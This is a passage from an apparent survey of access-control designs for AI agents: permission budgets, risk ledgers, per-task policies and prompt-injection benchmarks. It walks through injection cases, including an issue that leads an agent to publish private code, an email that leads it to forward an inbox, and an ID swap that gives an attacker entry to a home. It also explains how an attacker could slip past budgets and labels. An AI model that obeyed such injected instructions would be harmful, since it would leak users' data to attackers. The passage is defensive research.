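- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
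- It can change things or communicate externally.

Meta recommends supervision, such as human approval, for an agent that needs all three. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta but also covers agents that do damage without sending anything out.

The issuer records a property as soon as the agent holds a permission that carries it, and keeps the record until the session ends, even if the agent returns the permission. Otherwise, an agent could read a private file, give back its access and publish what it remembers. Sub-agents inherit the record, and an agent can't start a new session for itself.

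### How the price works

Each permission has a power, w, based on what it allows the agent to change. Parkinson and colleagues suggest 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. More powerful permissions have shorter leases. With the suggested settings, an agent can hold a read permission for up to 60 minutes and a write permission for up to 20.

The price rises as the session gets closer to the ceiling, through a multiplier that Parkinson and colleagues call stiffness:

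s = 1 / (1 − φ)

Here φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already has. Under the Rule of Two, a session with one property has φ = 1/3 and s = 1.5, and a session with two has φ = 2/3 and s = 3. A third property would make s infinite, but the issuer refuses such a request before it calculates any price.

The price also rises when an agent keeps asking. A hardening factor, h, starts at 1 and grows with every recent request, including refused ones. In the worked example, the effect of each request halves every 30 minutes. The agent pays, per minute:

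cost rate = s × sum of (h × w) over all borrowed permissions

Because s applies to the whole sum, a permission that brings the session closer to the ceiling raises the charge for everything else the agent has borrowed. The charge depends on everything the agent holds at that moment, so the agent can't lower it by assembling a dangerous combination in small steps.

The charges come out of a budget that refills at a steady rate up to a maximum. The steady refill removes the deadline that might tempt users to use up leftover units. The issuer grants a request only if the budget could cover charges at the new rate for a set period, ten minutes in the example. Otherwise, the request goes to the owner, who may approve a top-up only for that purpose. When the budget reaches zero, the issuer withdraws everything the agent has borrowed.

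Parkinson and colleagues propose that the agent's tool interface show how much each candidate tool call would add to the cost rate, along with the current charge for unused permissions. After a refusal, the interface would give the reason and any lower-cost alternative. With this information, the agent could return a permission early to stop the charge.

Unlike a person, an agent can compare prices at every step without tiring. However, it has no built-in tendency to save, so it is unclear whether visible prices change its choices. Parkinson and colleagues call this effect their central hypothesis but present no data on it. Showing prices is also risky because a high price can reveal to a compromised agent where the sensitive files are.

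### The bound and its assumptions

The budget puts a provable limit on how much extra power an agent can hold, and for how long. Let b be the budget at the start of a period of t minutes, r the refill per minute, and Δ the sum of any top-ups the owner approves. The budget can't fall below zero, so the agent can't spend more than b + rt + Δ. The charge per minute is at least the combined power of the borrowed permissions, since neither s nor h is ever below 1. It follows that:

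power × minutes, added up over the period ≤ b + rt + Δ

In the worked example, the budget holds at most 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute. Without top-ups, the agent can therefore use at most 600 + 5 × 60 = 900 unit-minutes of power in an hour, which is enough for 15 read permissions or five write permissions for the whole hour. If the session combines untrusted input with private data throughout, s is 3 and the limit falls to 300 unit-minutes, enough for access to five private repositories for an hour.

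Any budget that charges for time held would give a bound of this kind. Stiffness, hardening and visible prices add no guarantee of their own, though they affect how much an agent can get for its budget. Parkinson and colleagues' guarantees, including the one that the agent never breaks the ceiling, rest on four assumptions:

1. Every route by which the agent can act goes through the issuer, including the credentials that its tools hold.
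2. The baseline doesn't break the ceiling by itself.
3. The labels for untrusted input, sensitive data and external channels are correct.
4. Credentials expire with their leases, and the issuer can revoke them within a known time.

The first assumption is the most demanding. The GitHub assistant's classic access token violates it, because the server that holds the token can open every repository regardless of what the issuer has granted. The fourth is also hard to meet with existing tools. GitHub can issue tokens limited to named repositories, but they last an hour, so a 20-minute lease needs early revocation or an intermediary that blocks the token. A wrong label can defeat the ceiling, but the exposure bound still holds because it requires only that s is at least 1.

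### A build fix and an attack on GitHub

Parkinson and colleagues apply the model to the GitHub assistant. They chose the settings to make the model's behaviour visible and generated the timeline with a short simulation, so the figures are illustrative, not empirical. The user maintains a public repository, A, contributes to another public repository, D, and owns 48 private ones. The baseline lets the agent read the issues in A and D. Strangers can write those issues, so every session begins with untrusted input and s = 1.5.

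The user first asks the agent to fix a failing build in A. Reading the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Writing to a public repository adds an external channel, which raises s to 3, so reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. A careful agent reads for six minutes to find the fault and only then asks for write access. Because this is a second request, hardening raises the combined rate slightly, to 14 units a minute. Six minutes later, the agent has pushed the repair and returns both permissions, having used 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units in total. An agent that asked for both permissions at the start and kept them for 20 minutes would use 20 × 12 = 240 units.

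Most of the difference comes from returning the permissions early. If the second agent had also finished after 12 minutes and returned all its permissions, it would have used 144 units. Reading first accounts for the remaining 51 units. Both plans fit within a full budget of 600 units, so the budget wouldn't force the agent to choose the one that uses less. The saving depends on the agent considering how much of the budget its permissions use.

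In the second task, the agent summarises the issues in D, one of which contains an injected instruction to collect and publish the user's private code. The agent starts requesting read access to private repositories, one a minute. The session now combines untrusted input with private data, so s is 3, and hardening makes each request cost more than the last. The cost rate rises from 3.5 units a minute with one private repository to 49.3 with eight.

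After four minutes, the agent tries to publish the code through a pull request in D. The ceiling blocks this because it would complete the forbidden combination. Four minutes later, the remaining budget is too small for a ninth repository, so the issuer escalates to the owner. The issuer adds the next 21 requests to the same message, so the owner sees one agent asking for access to 22 private repositories to summarise some issues. When the budget runs out about ten minutes later, the issuer withdraws access to all eight repositories. The agent tries to publish once more and fails again, because the session's record still shows private data.

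The ceiling stops the leak, while the budget only limits the agent to eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each. An agent can read a file in seconds, so a faster attacker would use much less of the budget. If the compromised agent held each repository for six seconds, copied it and gave the permission back, the example's rules would let it go through all 48 in about five minutes for roughly 100 units. It would then have every private repository in memory without ever having exceeded the exposure bound.

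An attacker can also use the budget to obstruct the owner. Once the injected agent has used it up, legitimate tasks must wait until it refills, and the burst of requests makes the owner's next request use more of the budget. The ceiling also blocks some legitimate work. An agent that has read public issues and private code can't publish anything for the rest of the session, even if the user wants to move private code into a public repository. Parkinson and colleagues suggest an exception that the owner approves each time, or a trusted step that cleans the material and passes it to a new session. The exception makes the ceiling's protection depend on how carefully the owner reviews each request.

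### The Irreversibility Budget

How long an agent holds access is a poor measure of risk for actions that do their damage at once. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) instead charges each action for the residual loss, which is what the organisation would still lose after every available refund, cancellation and repair. A draft order that the buyer can cancel uses little of the budget, while a signed long-term contract uses much more. Because the loss is uncertain in advance, the system charges a cautious estimate. In the study's simulation, the actual loss exceeds this estimate only 5% of the time.

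A shared ledger records the risk charge for each action. When an agent proposes an action, the ledger checks the budgets of the agent, its workflow and the organisation. If all three have room, it reserves the amount; otherwise it refuses the action. It confirms the charge when the action goes ahead, or cancels it if the agent abandons the action. Reserving the amount first prevents two agents from using the same remaining allowance. Agents never set their own risk charges. A trusted registry identifies the type of action from the tool and the request, and the system charges any unidentified action at the highest matching rate.

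Mohammadi tested the idea on a simulated fleet of 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000. The company tolerates $250,000 of exposure per trading day. It recovers 75% of an order's value on average, but the ledger charges 52%, the cautious estimate of the loss. A run lasts 1,000 time steps. During 50 of them, a supplier's price alert makes every agent 100 times as likely to propose a purchase. These probabilities imply about 125 proposals during the alert and about 24 in the rest of the run.

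Mohammadi compared the ledger with local limits, which cap each order and each agent's rate of ordering. Over 300 runs, the local limits approved every purchase, and exposure exceeded the tolerance every time, averaging 2.4 times its level. With the shared budget, exposure never exceeded the tolerance. It settled at about 0.48 times the tolerance, because the ledger charges 52% of an order's value and the company loses only 25% on average.

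When the fleet grew from 50 agents to 1,000, exposure under local limits rose from 2.4 to 48 times the tolerance, while the budget still held. This increase follows from the set-up, which kept the tolerance at $250,000 as the fleet became 20 times as large. With ten agents, the local limits were safe. Limits per agent therefore stop protecting an organisation if it adds agents without lowering the limits.

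A much stricter limit for each agent would also keep the total down, but would waste most of the allowance. Dividing $250,000 equally among 50 agents gives each one $5,000, while a typical $15,000 order carries a charge of $7,800. Most orders would therefore exceed an agent's share, even on a day when the other 49 agents buy nothing. The same waste occurred in Molloy and colleagues' simulation when employees received their tokens in advance.

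Another alternative is a circuit breaker that stops the fleet once losses become visible. In the simulation, losses ended at 1.03 times the tolerance when they were visible instantly, but at 2.2 times when they became visible 50 steps late, because the agents had already placed the orders by then.

### What the budget refuses

The shared budget stays within the tolerance by refusing purchases. It admitted all routine purchases before the price alert but only 14% of those during it. Once the allowance ran out during the alert, routine purchases had to wait until the next period. Mohammadi counts the purchases admitted but not the profit lost on the others. The simulation therefore can't show whether refusing them was worthwhile, since the company may have wanted to buy during the price spike.

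A larger budget allows more work but weakens the protection. With a budget twice the tolerance, up to 33% of runs exceeded the tolerance. Better scheduling recovers some of the lost work. When one workflow went out of control and drained the shared budget, a normally behaving workflow completed 48% of its purchases. Giving each workflow its own limit raised this to 89%. Letting an approver authorise up to 50 extra purchases per period restored 93% of the work after the alert, but added $75,000 of exposure, which the ledger recorded as approved risk.

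### Wrong prices and shared causes

The ledger guarantees only that the recorded charges stay within the budget. This follows from the check it makes before each reservation, provided that it knows who is spending and that every copy of the accounts agrees. Actual losses stay within the tolerance only if the prices are right. Mohammadi changed the prices and the behaviour of losses to see how the protection fails:

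| Condition in the simulation | Runs that exceeded the tolerance |
|---|---|
| Correct prices | 0% |
| Charges set at half the correct level | 32% |
| Colluding agents declare final transfers as refundable | 77% |
| The shared alert cuts average recovery from 75% to 25% | 59% |
| The same, with prices corrected after five time steps | 39% |

The drop in recovery shows how correlated losses cause the ledger to undercharge. When many agents buy for the same reason, their orders can go bad together. The company then loses 75% of an order's value on average, but the ledger still charges 52%. If such orders used up the whole budget, the average loss would be about 1.4 times the tolerance, but the accounts would show no problem. Correcting the ledger's prices helps only if it happens almost at once. In a 50-step alert, a correction delayed by ten steps was no better than none.

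Charges that are too high do more visible damage. At four times the correct charge, the agents carried out only 5% of the purchases they proposed, by value. Somebody would soon notice and could lower the charge, whereas nobody would notice a charge that is too low until the losses arrive. It is therefore safer to overcharge when the correct charge is uncertain. Charging every order at its full price is a poor way to do this, though. When some orders were refundable and others final, charging by type let through 1.8 times as much value.

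To see whether shared causes affect real agents, Mohammadi analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public test suites, τ-bench and AgentDojo. In AgentDojo, an average of 84% of the agents that encountered the same injected instruction produced the same external effect. This supports the concern that agents fail together. But Mohammadi formed the fleets in this analysis by grouping separate test runs that shared a task or an injected instruction, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents in a real company would encounter the same trigger.

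The simulation also leaves out refunds, so it never tests the full cycle of reserving, confirming and cancelling. This probably makes the budget look more restrictive than it would be. The simulation draws the correct prices from a distribution that Mohammadi wrote into it, which makes the budget look safer. A company may be able to estimate how much of a cancelled order it will recover, but it would find it much harder to estimate the loss from a leaked salary or a deleted database. Mohammadi suggests separate budgets for losses that have no common unit, but doesn't test them.

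### Permissions that combine across agents

A risk budget registers an action only when an agent attempts it. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) checks the permissions of a whole fleet of agents for dangerous combinations before the fleet runs.

The method represents the organisation as a tree, with departments as branches and individual resources as leaves. It measures the distance between two actions by how far up the tree one must go to find a unit that contains both actions' resources. Two files in the same finance team are therefore close together, while a bank transfer and a software release are far apart. Each level further up multiplies the distance by four, and sensitive resources can up to double it. Parisel calls the result the blast radius.

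Next, the method draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can influence the second, either by writing something the second reads or by exchanging messages with it. The distance between their permissions must also meet a minimum that security staff choose. An agent's effective autonomy consists of its own permitted actions and those of every agent it can reach along the arrows.

Parisel's worked example includes an agent that can write bank transfers and approve entries in a signing queue. A second agent reads that queue and can open a software product's release manifest. The distance between their permissions is about 0.22, well below the limit of 0.5 for any one agent, so reviewing each agent separately reveals no problem. The method still flags the pair for review, because the first agent's approval unlocks the manifest for the second, and the first can also influence the second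 through the queue.

Parisel proves that the distance measure is mathematically consistent and that a warning never disappears when security staff lower the threshold or add agents to the group under review. The rest depends on the staff's inputs: the tree, the sensitivity labels, the threshold and the list of approvals that unlock each resource. The distance reflects the organisation's structure, not the severity of an action, so reading a file and deleting it are at distance zero from each other.

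Parisel has not measured how many warnings would be false alarms. The number could be high, because the method ignores time and the order of steps, and assumes every message channel carries influence in both directions. In a fleet where any agent can message any other, it could attribute nearly all the fleet's permissions to each agent, leaving security staff little basis for deciding which links to cut.

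## Policies written for each task: designs and their own tests

Budgets and ceilings limit how much an agent can do, but someone still has to specify which tool calls each task needs. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has no developer to do this in advance, so the system has to predict the permissions from the wording of the request. Some designs use rules that an administrator wrote earlier, while others use a language model, an optimisation program or labels on the data.

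One email task shows how they differ. Alice asks her assistant to read her unread work messages and reply to any urgent ones. Bob, a colleague, has sent an urgent question. A stranger has sent a message with an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. A good policy lets the assistant read the mail and reply to Bob, but stops it from forwarding the inbox.

### Rules that administrators write in advance

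In *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026), administrators write the rules, either in a special-purpose language or by filling in a form. Developers add about ten lines of code to an agent, which then sends the details of each tool call to a central server. The server checks them against the rules and allows the call, denies it or sends it for review. A rule can refer to the agent's identity, the kind of tool, the target address, earlier events in the session and the arguments the agent fills in, such as an email's subject.

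Alice's company might have a rule that blocks an agent from emailing outside addresses once it has read a stranger's message. Her assistant could then reply to Bob but not forward her inbox to an outside address. Because the administrator wrote the rule without knowing what Alice would ask for, it would also stop the assistant from answering an urgent message from a customer.

AgentGuard matches calls against its rules deterministically, but it can also have a language model check a call, and that check is not deterministic. The agent's side reports its own identity, role and trust level, so a false report can produce a wrong decision even when the rule is correct. A badly written rule affects every agent the server manages until somebody notices. Luo and colleagues present a design and working software but no experiment. They compare AgentGuard's features with those of ten other systems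 but do not measure how many attacks it stops or how much work it blocks.

### Policies that a model writes and code enforces

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, argue that nobody can write rules in advance for every situation a general-purpose assistant will meet. Ideally, a personal security expert would write a policy for each request. Their system, Conseca, uses a language model instead:

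1. The policy model receives Alice's request, the documentation for her assistant's tools, and context that the developer trusts, such as the date and a list of email addresses. It never receives the text of her messages.
2. For each command, the model writes whether the assistant may use it, what its arguments must look like, and a reason that a person can read.
3. Ordinary code checks every command against this policy. If it refuses a command, it returns the reason to the assistant, which can try something else.

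For a request almost identical to Alice's, Conseca's policy allowed email only from Alice, to a company address, with the word "urgent" in the subject, and it prohibited deleting messages. These rules would stop the stranger's attack. But the policy set no condition on the body of the email, so an attacker with a company address could still receive the inbox's contents in a message marked urgent. The policy would also block a reply to Bob with the subject "Server down".

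Enforcement is deterministic, but a model predicts what the policy should be. A stranger's message can't influence the policy, although other text might. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that an email address is long enough to hold an instruction. Their prototype also trusts file names. If the assistant saves attachments, a stranger can choose some of those names.

They tested Conseca with Gemini 1.5 Pro on 20 file and email tasks, with five trials.

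| Policy | Tasks completed out of 20 | Blocked inappropriate forwarding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed: everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed: no changes at all | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

The last column depends on one planted email, which told the agent to forward messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except "perform the tasks in urgent emails", where the user may have wanted it. The result shows that the same action can be right for one request and wrong for another, and that a model can write policies that reflect this. One hand-written injection is weak evidence of how often attacks would succeed.

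### Policies that change during the task

Conseca handles requests such as "carry out the tasks in my manager's email" poorly, because the policy model can't read the email that describes the tasks. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the policy change as the agent gets more information.

A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids a tool when its arguments meet certain conditions. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request. After each tool call, the model decides, without reading the result, whether the result could affect what the agent needs. If so, it reads the result and proposes a new policy.

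Progent then compares the old and new policies with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. The solver looks for a tool call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, changing P to P′ is a narrowing when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Progent treats any policy change that adds a permission as an expansion, even if the change also removes ten others. It automatically applies changes that only remove permissions, but expansions need approval. A person can decide whether to approve them, or a setting can accept or refuse them all.

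Suppose the first policy only lets Alice's assistant read her unread mail. After the assistant opens Bob's message, the model proposes allowing email to Bob. Because this would expand the policy, Progent asks Alice to approve it. Progent would also ask her if the stranger's message caused the model to propose allowing email to the outside address, and she could refuse. Progent can narrow a policy without asking the user. In Shi and colleagues' example, an agent approved to post on Slack learns the user's Slack name, and Progent restricts it to messages to that name.

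Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can only shrink, however badly an attacker misleads the model. This limits leaks, but an attacker can still obstruct the task. If a malicious message led the model to withdraw permission to email Bob, the change would take effect at once because it shrinks the set.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as both the agent and the policy writer. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which simulates banking, travel, Slack and office work, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on Agent Security Bench, which covers ten other scenarios. Agents completed about as many user tasks as they did without Progent. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on Agent Security Bench used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

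Shi and colleagues approved every expansion in these runs to imitate a careless user. The solver therefore blocked nothing, and the low rates show how well GPT-4o wrote policies. The first policy alone, with no updates, reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. With human review, the rate was 0%, but Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer who would always reject a malicious address. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, which suggests that review would rarely interrupt the user. Three attacks that targeted the policy model, for example by telling it to allow all tools, raised the success rate only slightly.

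*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile tool results may lead Progent's updates to relax its restrictions. The solver prevents this only if whoever approves expansions refuses the bad ones.

### The smallest set of permissions

In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) calculate permissions from information that services such as Gmail already publish. They object to using a model for this because telling it in plain language to follow least privilege doesn't guarantee that it will. Gmail and similar services use OAuth, a standard that lets people give an app access to an account without sharing the password. OAuth divides access into scopes, each of which allows a set of operations, such as reading email.

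MiniScope treats one scope as broader than another if it allows all the same operations and more. The agent submits a plan, and MiniScope looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers every operation in it:

minimise the sum of cost(v) × x(v) over all scopes v

Here x(v) is 1 if MiniScope selects scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and cost(v) is the number of operations that v allows.

Picking the narrowest scope for each operation separately can give a worse result than picking scopes for the whole task. Suppose a task needs two operations. One scope allows the first operation and two others, a second scope allows the second operation and two others, and a third scope allows both operations and two others. Picking separately gives the first two scopes, whose operation counts add up to 3 + 3 = 6, while the third scope alone allows 4. Such choices are common. In Google Calendar, for example,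 24 of the 37 operations are available through more than one branch of the scope hierarchy.

MiniScope asks the user to allow the selected scopes once, for the session, or always. It then checks each tool call against the approved scopes and adds the user's credentials itself, so the agent never holds them. For Alice's task, it would request permission to read and send email. If the stranger's message told the assistant to delete mail, MiniScope would need a broader scope and would ask her again. But forwarding the inbox uses the permission to send email that she has already granted. Zhu and colleagues state that MiniScope doesn't protect against attacks that stay within the granted scopes.

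The calculation and the check are deterministic, but an injected instruction can change the plan that goes into them. MiniScope would then find the smallest set of permissions that the attacker's plan needs, and only Alice could stop that plan.

Counting operations is also a crude measure of danger. A scope that only allows deletion would score as less dangerous than one that allows five kinds of reading. MiniScope merges Google Calendar's scopes for reading public events and reading the user's own events, because both allow the same operations. Developers can substitute another cost function, but somebody has to choose it. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the lowest-cost set is unique. If two sets tie, the formula doesn't favor the safer one.

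Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on requests that a language model wrote for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. They also gave five models the same plans and asked them to choose the scopes. Proprietary models matched MiniScope's solution for 70–83% of requests, and open-source models for 20–34%. GPT-5, the best of the five, chose permissions that allowed on average 3–12% more operations than MiniScope's. Since MiniScope's own cost function defines the right answer, these figures measure agreement with MiniScope and provide little evidence about safety.

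MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it asked for confirmation on 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. Zhu and colleagues did not run an attack benchmark. They found that six connectors in ChatGPT and Claude requested more access than their advertised functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested scopes covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough.

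### Labels that follow the data

A permission to send email allows both an ordinary reply and an email that leaks the contents of the user's inbox. SEAgent and CaMeL are designed to tell the two apart by tracking where information came from.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SEAgent, which gives every tool five labels. Three describe what the tool acts on, how sensitive the action is, and whether the tool reads, writes or executes. The other two describe whether its results are trustworthy and whether they are personal. As the agent works, SEAgent builds a graph with an arrow wherever information passes from one tool or agent to another. Before each tool call, it searches the graph for paths that match a rule. One rule denies any path from an external, unfiltered source to a tool that makes changes of moderate or high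 sensitivity.

If the administrator labels Alice's mailbox as external and unfiltered, this rule stops the forwarding, no matter how the stranger words the instruction. It also stops the reply to Bob, because the assistant has read the same mailbox. The administrator could write an exception for company addresses or have SEAgent ask Alice. But then the administrator would have to anticipate the task or Alice would have to review the request, as in the other designs.

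SEAgent matches paths against rules deterministically, and injected text can't change a label. But SEAgent allows any call that matches no rule, so a missing rule or a wrong label can let through a call that should be blocked. Ji and colleagues had a language model propose labels and then corrected them by hand.

With the corrected labels, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo or on InjecAgent, another collection of prompt injections. Against an unprotected agent, 39.1% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded. Ji and colleagues tested ordinary work on a different benchmark, API-Bank, so the 0% doesn't show how much of AgentDojo's legitimate email work the rules would block. On API-Bank, SEAgent chose the right tools and arguments in 74.7% of one-tool tasks and 71.3% of two-tool tasks, compared with 70.3% and 79.3% for the unprotected agent.

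SEAgent raised two false alarms on these tasks. Both times, the agent had consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would prevent the false alarms. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so an attacker's text could then reach the health records.

SEAgent also clears the agent's memory after each request and has a language model select which earlier messages to restore. In Ji and colleagues' test of this feature, accuracy on two-tool tasks was 50.0%, compared with 74.4% for the unprotected agent. Losing track of earlier steps can therefore lower accuracy more than the rules do.

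CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2025, divides the agent into two models. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a privileged model that plans the work from the user's request alone and a quarantined model that processes untrusted data and has no access to tools. For Alice, the privileged model would write a short program that fetches the unread messages, uses the quarantined model to identify the urgent ones, and replies to their senders. An interpreter runs the program, records where each piece of data came from and checks a security policy before each tool call. The stranger's message can't add a forwarding step to the program, because the privileged model never reads the message.

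The message can still influence the data that the program uses. Ji and colleagues asked a CaMeL agent in a simulated smart home to let the owner's daughter in, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had added another ID to the message, and the agent gave access to the attacker. A policy that allowed the owner's request would probably have allowed the attack too, because the owner had told the agent to take the ID from the message. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, however, describes CaMeL's policies as able to stop such substitutions.

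*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo and completed a comparable share of tasks. But Shi and colleagues note that it reduces utility and requires developers to change the agent's internal design. A wrong plan is also a problem because the program can't easily adapt when a message shows that the task needs another step.

### A judge that scores risk and its own uncertainty

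In 1997, Thomas and Sandhu proposed task-based access control, which grants people permissions for one task at a time. It needs a list of known tasks and the permissions each requires. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (Fleming, Kundu and Kompella, 2025) replaces the list with a language model so that the system can handle tasks nobody foresaw.

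The agent submits its goal to this judge, which also receives a list of tools with a risk score for each. The judge produces three things: a policy for the task, a combined risk score R, and an estimate v of its own uncertainty, from 0 to 1. Fleming and colleagues suggest setting R to the highest score of any tool in the policy. A decision engine then compares both numbers with thresholds:

escalate to a person if R > 8.0 or v > 0.6; otherwise approve

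The thresholds come from two worked cases. In the first, a security agent wants to isolate a compromised database and restore a backup. Changing the firewall has a risk of 9.5 and restoring the backup a risk of 7.0, so R is 9.5. The situation is new, and the judge sets v at 0.75. An analyst reviews the plan and approves a credential that lasts about ten minutes. In the second case, a business agent wants to count new sales leads and post the total on Slack. R is 3.0 and v is 0.10, so the system approves the request automatically.

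Suppose reading mail has a risk of 5 for Alice's task and sending it has a risk of 4. If the judge is confident, the system approves both without asking anyone. The policy lists tools and permitted operations but not recipients, so the resulting credential would also let the assistant forward the inbox to anyone.

Only the comparison with the thresholds and the later check on the credential are deterministic. The judge writes the policy and calculates both scores from a goal that the agent describes. An injected instruction that has already taken over the agent can shape that description. Fleming and colleagues acknowledge the danger but leave defences to future work. Ordinary code could at least calculate the highest risk score, so that the attacker would have one fewer number to manipulate.

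Taking the highest score also misses combinations of low-risk tools that are dangerous together. Adding the scores would help, but it would also penalise long, harmless tasks.

The two thresholds don't account for how risk and uncertainty interact. If v were exactly the probability that the judge's plan is wrong, the system would approve a task with a risk of 7.9 and a 59% chance of a wrong plan, but would ask a person about one with a risk of 8.1 and a 1% chance. Multiplying risk by uncertainty gives about 4.7 for the first task and 0.08 for the second. Not every wrong plan is harmful, but a rule based on this product would send the first task to a person well before the second.

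Nobody knows how closely v would match the real error rate. Fleming and colleagues suggest estimating v by running the judge several times, or by asking several models and measuring how much their policies differ. But models can make the same mistake, especially if they all read the same misleading description. The proposal includes no experiment, so it offers no evidence on how often the judge would be wrong, or whether its errors would be concentrated among the requests it marks as uncertain.

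### Should a language model decide on access?

The case for using a language model is that it can interpret a new request, which a fixed rule can't. In Tsai and Bagdasarian's test, a fixed restrictive policy was perfectly safe, but the agent completed no tasks under it.

Opponents reply that a guard must work under attack. Christodorescu and colleagues made this argument by comparing models with the no-execute bit. They recommend checking a model's decisions against reliable outside information, and cite SkillFence, which uses a person's browsing history and installed apps to correct a voice assistant that misunderstands a command.

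Models also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested a model that translated written policies into a rule language in a single step. For policies meant to prohibit something, 62.5% of the resulting rules were wrong, often because they contained no active prohibition. Another common error was to let any nurse open a patient's record when the policy allowed only the assigned nurse. Such rules are valid code, so a syntax check doesn't catch the errors, and a system that enforces the rules exactly can still make the wrong access decisions. These results are for a simple baseline, and a more careful process could do better.

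There is some evidence that a model can recognise which decisions it should leave to people. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a model that predicts whether a user would grant an agent access to data. Its predictions were 94.4% accurate when it was highly confident. Without any record of the user's earlier choices, overall accuracy was only 66.9%. This supports escalating uncertain cases, but the study also found that users often grant too much access, so a model can predict their choices accurately and still be unsafe.

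Much of the disagreement is about what the model reads and what happens when it is wrong. Conseca's policy model works from the user's request and trusted context, while the judge that Fleming and colleagues propose relies on a description from the agent it is supposed to control. Progent's model reads untrusted text but can't add a permission without approval. These restrictions matter more than whether a system contains a language model, since even MiniScope depends on a plan that a model wrote.

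Two later designs restrict the model further. In *ActGov* (2026), a language model drafts rules before anyone uses the agent, drawing on tool documentation, records of harmless tasks and attacks that earlier rules missed. A solver must then confirm that the rules satisfy fixed security requirements. Drafting the rules in advance gives people time to find mistakes, but the rules can't be tailored to a task nobody anticipated. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, which predicts a permission ceiling for a coding task before the agent reads any text from the repository. If the agent delegates work to other agents, their permissions must stay within that ceiling. A task that turns out to need more access than the request suggested would exceed it.

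The published tests don't show which restriction interferes least with agents' work. Shi and colleagues measured attacks and completed tasks on the same benchmarks, Ji and colleagues measured them on different benchmarks, and Zhu and colleagues measured permissions and simulated confirmations. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed criteria for evaluating least privilege, and recommends measuring wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

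## Benchmark comparisons: attacks stopped and work completed

A shared benchmark gives every defence the same tasks and attacks, so the results are easier to compare than those from developers' separate tests. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, October 2026) tested a new risk-based policy system of the same name alongside 13 other defences on four benchmarks. On the hardest benchmark, fewer than half as many attacks succeeded against an agent protected by RATION as against an undefended agent, and the two agents completed about as much work. In tests where the researchers switched on the controls one at a time, most of this protection came from limits that users had stated in their requests, and the thresholds that RATION learned from past behaviour added little.

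### What the four benchmarks ask agents to do

Each benchmark gives an agent a user's task in a simulated environment and plants a prompt injection where the agent will read it. *AgentDojo* (2024) started with 97 tasks and 629 attack cases. It now has more than 900 pairings of a task with an attacker's goal, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). For example, a user might ask for a summary of unread emails while the planted text tells the agent to send calendar events to an outside server. After the run, a program rather than a language model inspects the environment to determine whether the attack worked.

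Agent Security Bench (ASB) is simpler, with one-step tasks for specialist agents such as a legal consultant and a system administrator. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that AgentDojo is also too easy, because an agent can plan 91 of the 97 tasks from the user's request alone. To pay a bill stored in a named file, for instance, the agent only has to read the file and send the money. A defence that fixes the plan at the start and ignores everything else will look safe and useful on such tasks.

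Li and colleagues built AgentDyn to close this loophole. It has 60 tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life, and 560 attack cases. A task takes 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo, and the agent chooses from about 33 tools instead of 20. Every task requires the agent to change its plan and includes at least one helpful third-party instruction, such as an instruction to log in on a checkout page, so a defence that ignores all outside instructions will fail.

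*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest benchmark, built from more than 50 simulated services, including Gmail, PayPal and Salesforce, across 14 domains, from finance to medicine. It has 2,806 ordinary tasks, 1,998 tasks in which an outsider plants an injection, and 1,878 tasks in which the user is the attacker. Du and colleagues used the first two sets. An automated attacker refined the injections until they worked on a stand-in agent, which makes them harder to resist than AgentDojo's standard wording. They can also appear in places that AgentDojo doesn't cover, such as the descriptions of the agent's tools.

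### Why one score is not enough

The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker achieves their goal. It means little without the task completion rate, because an agent that does nothing would also have an attack success rate of zero. Li and colleagues tested CaMeL, which plans the whole task before reading any untrusted data, on AgentDyn with four models. No attack succeeded with any of the models, but the agents also completed no tasks.

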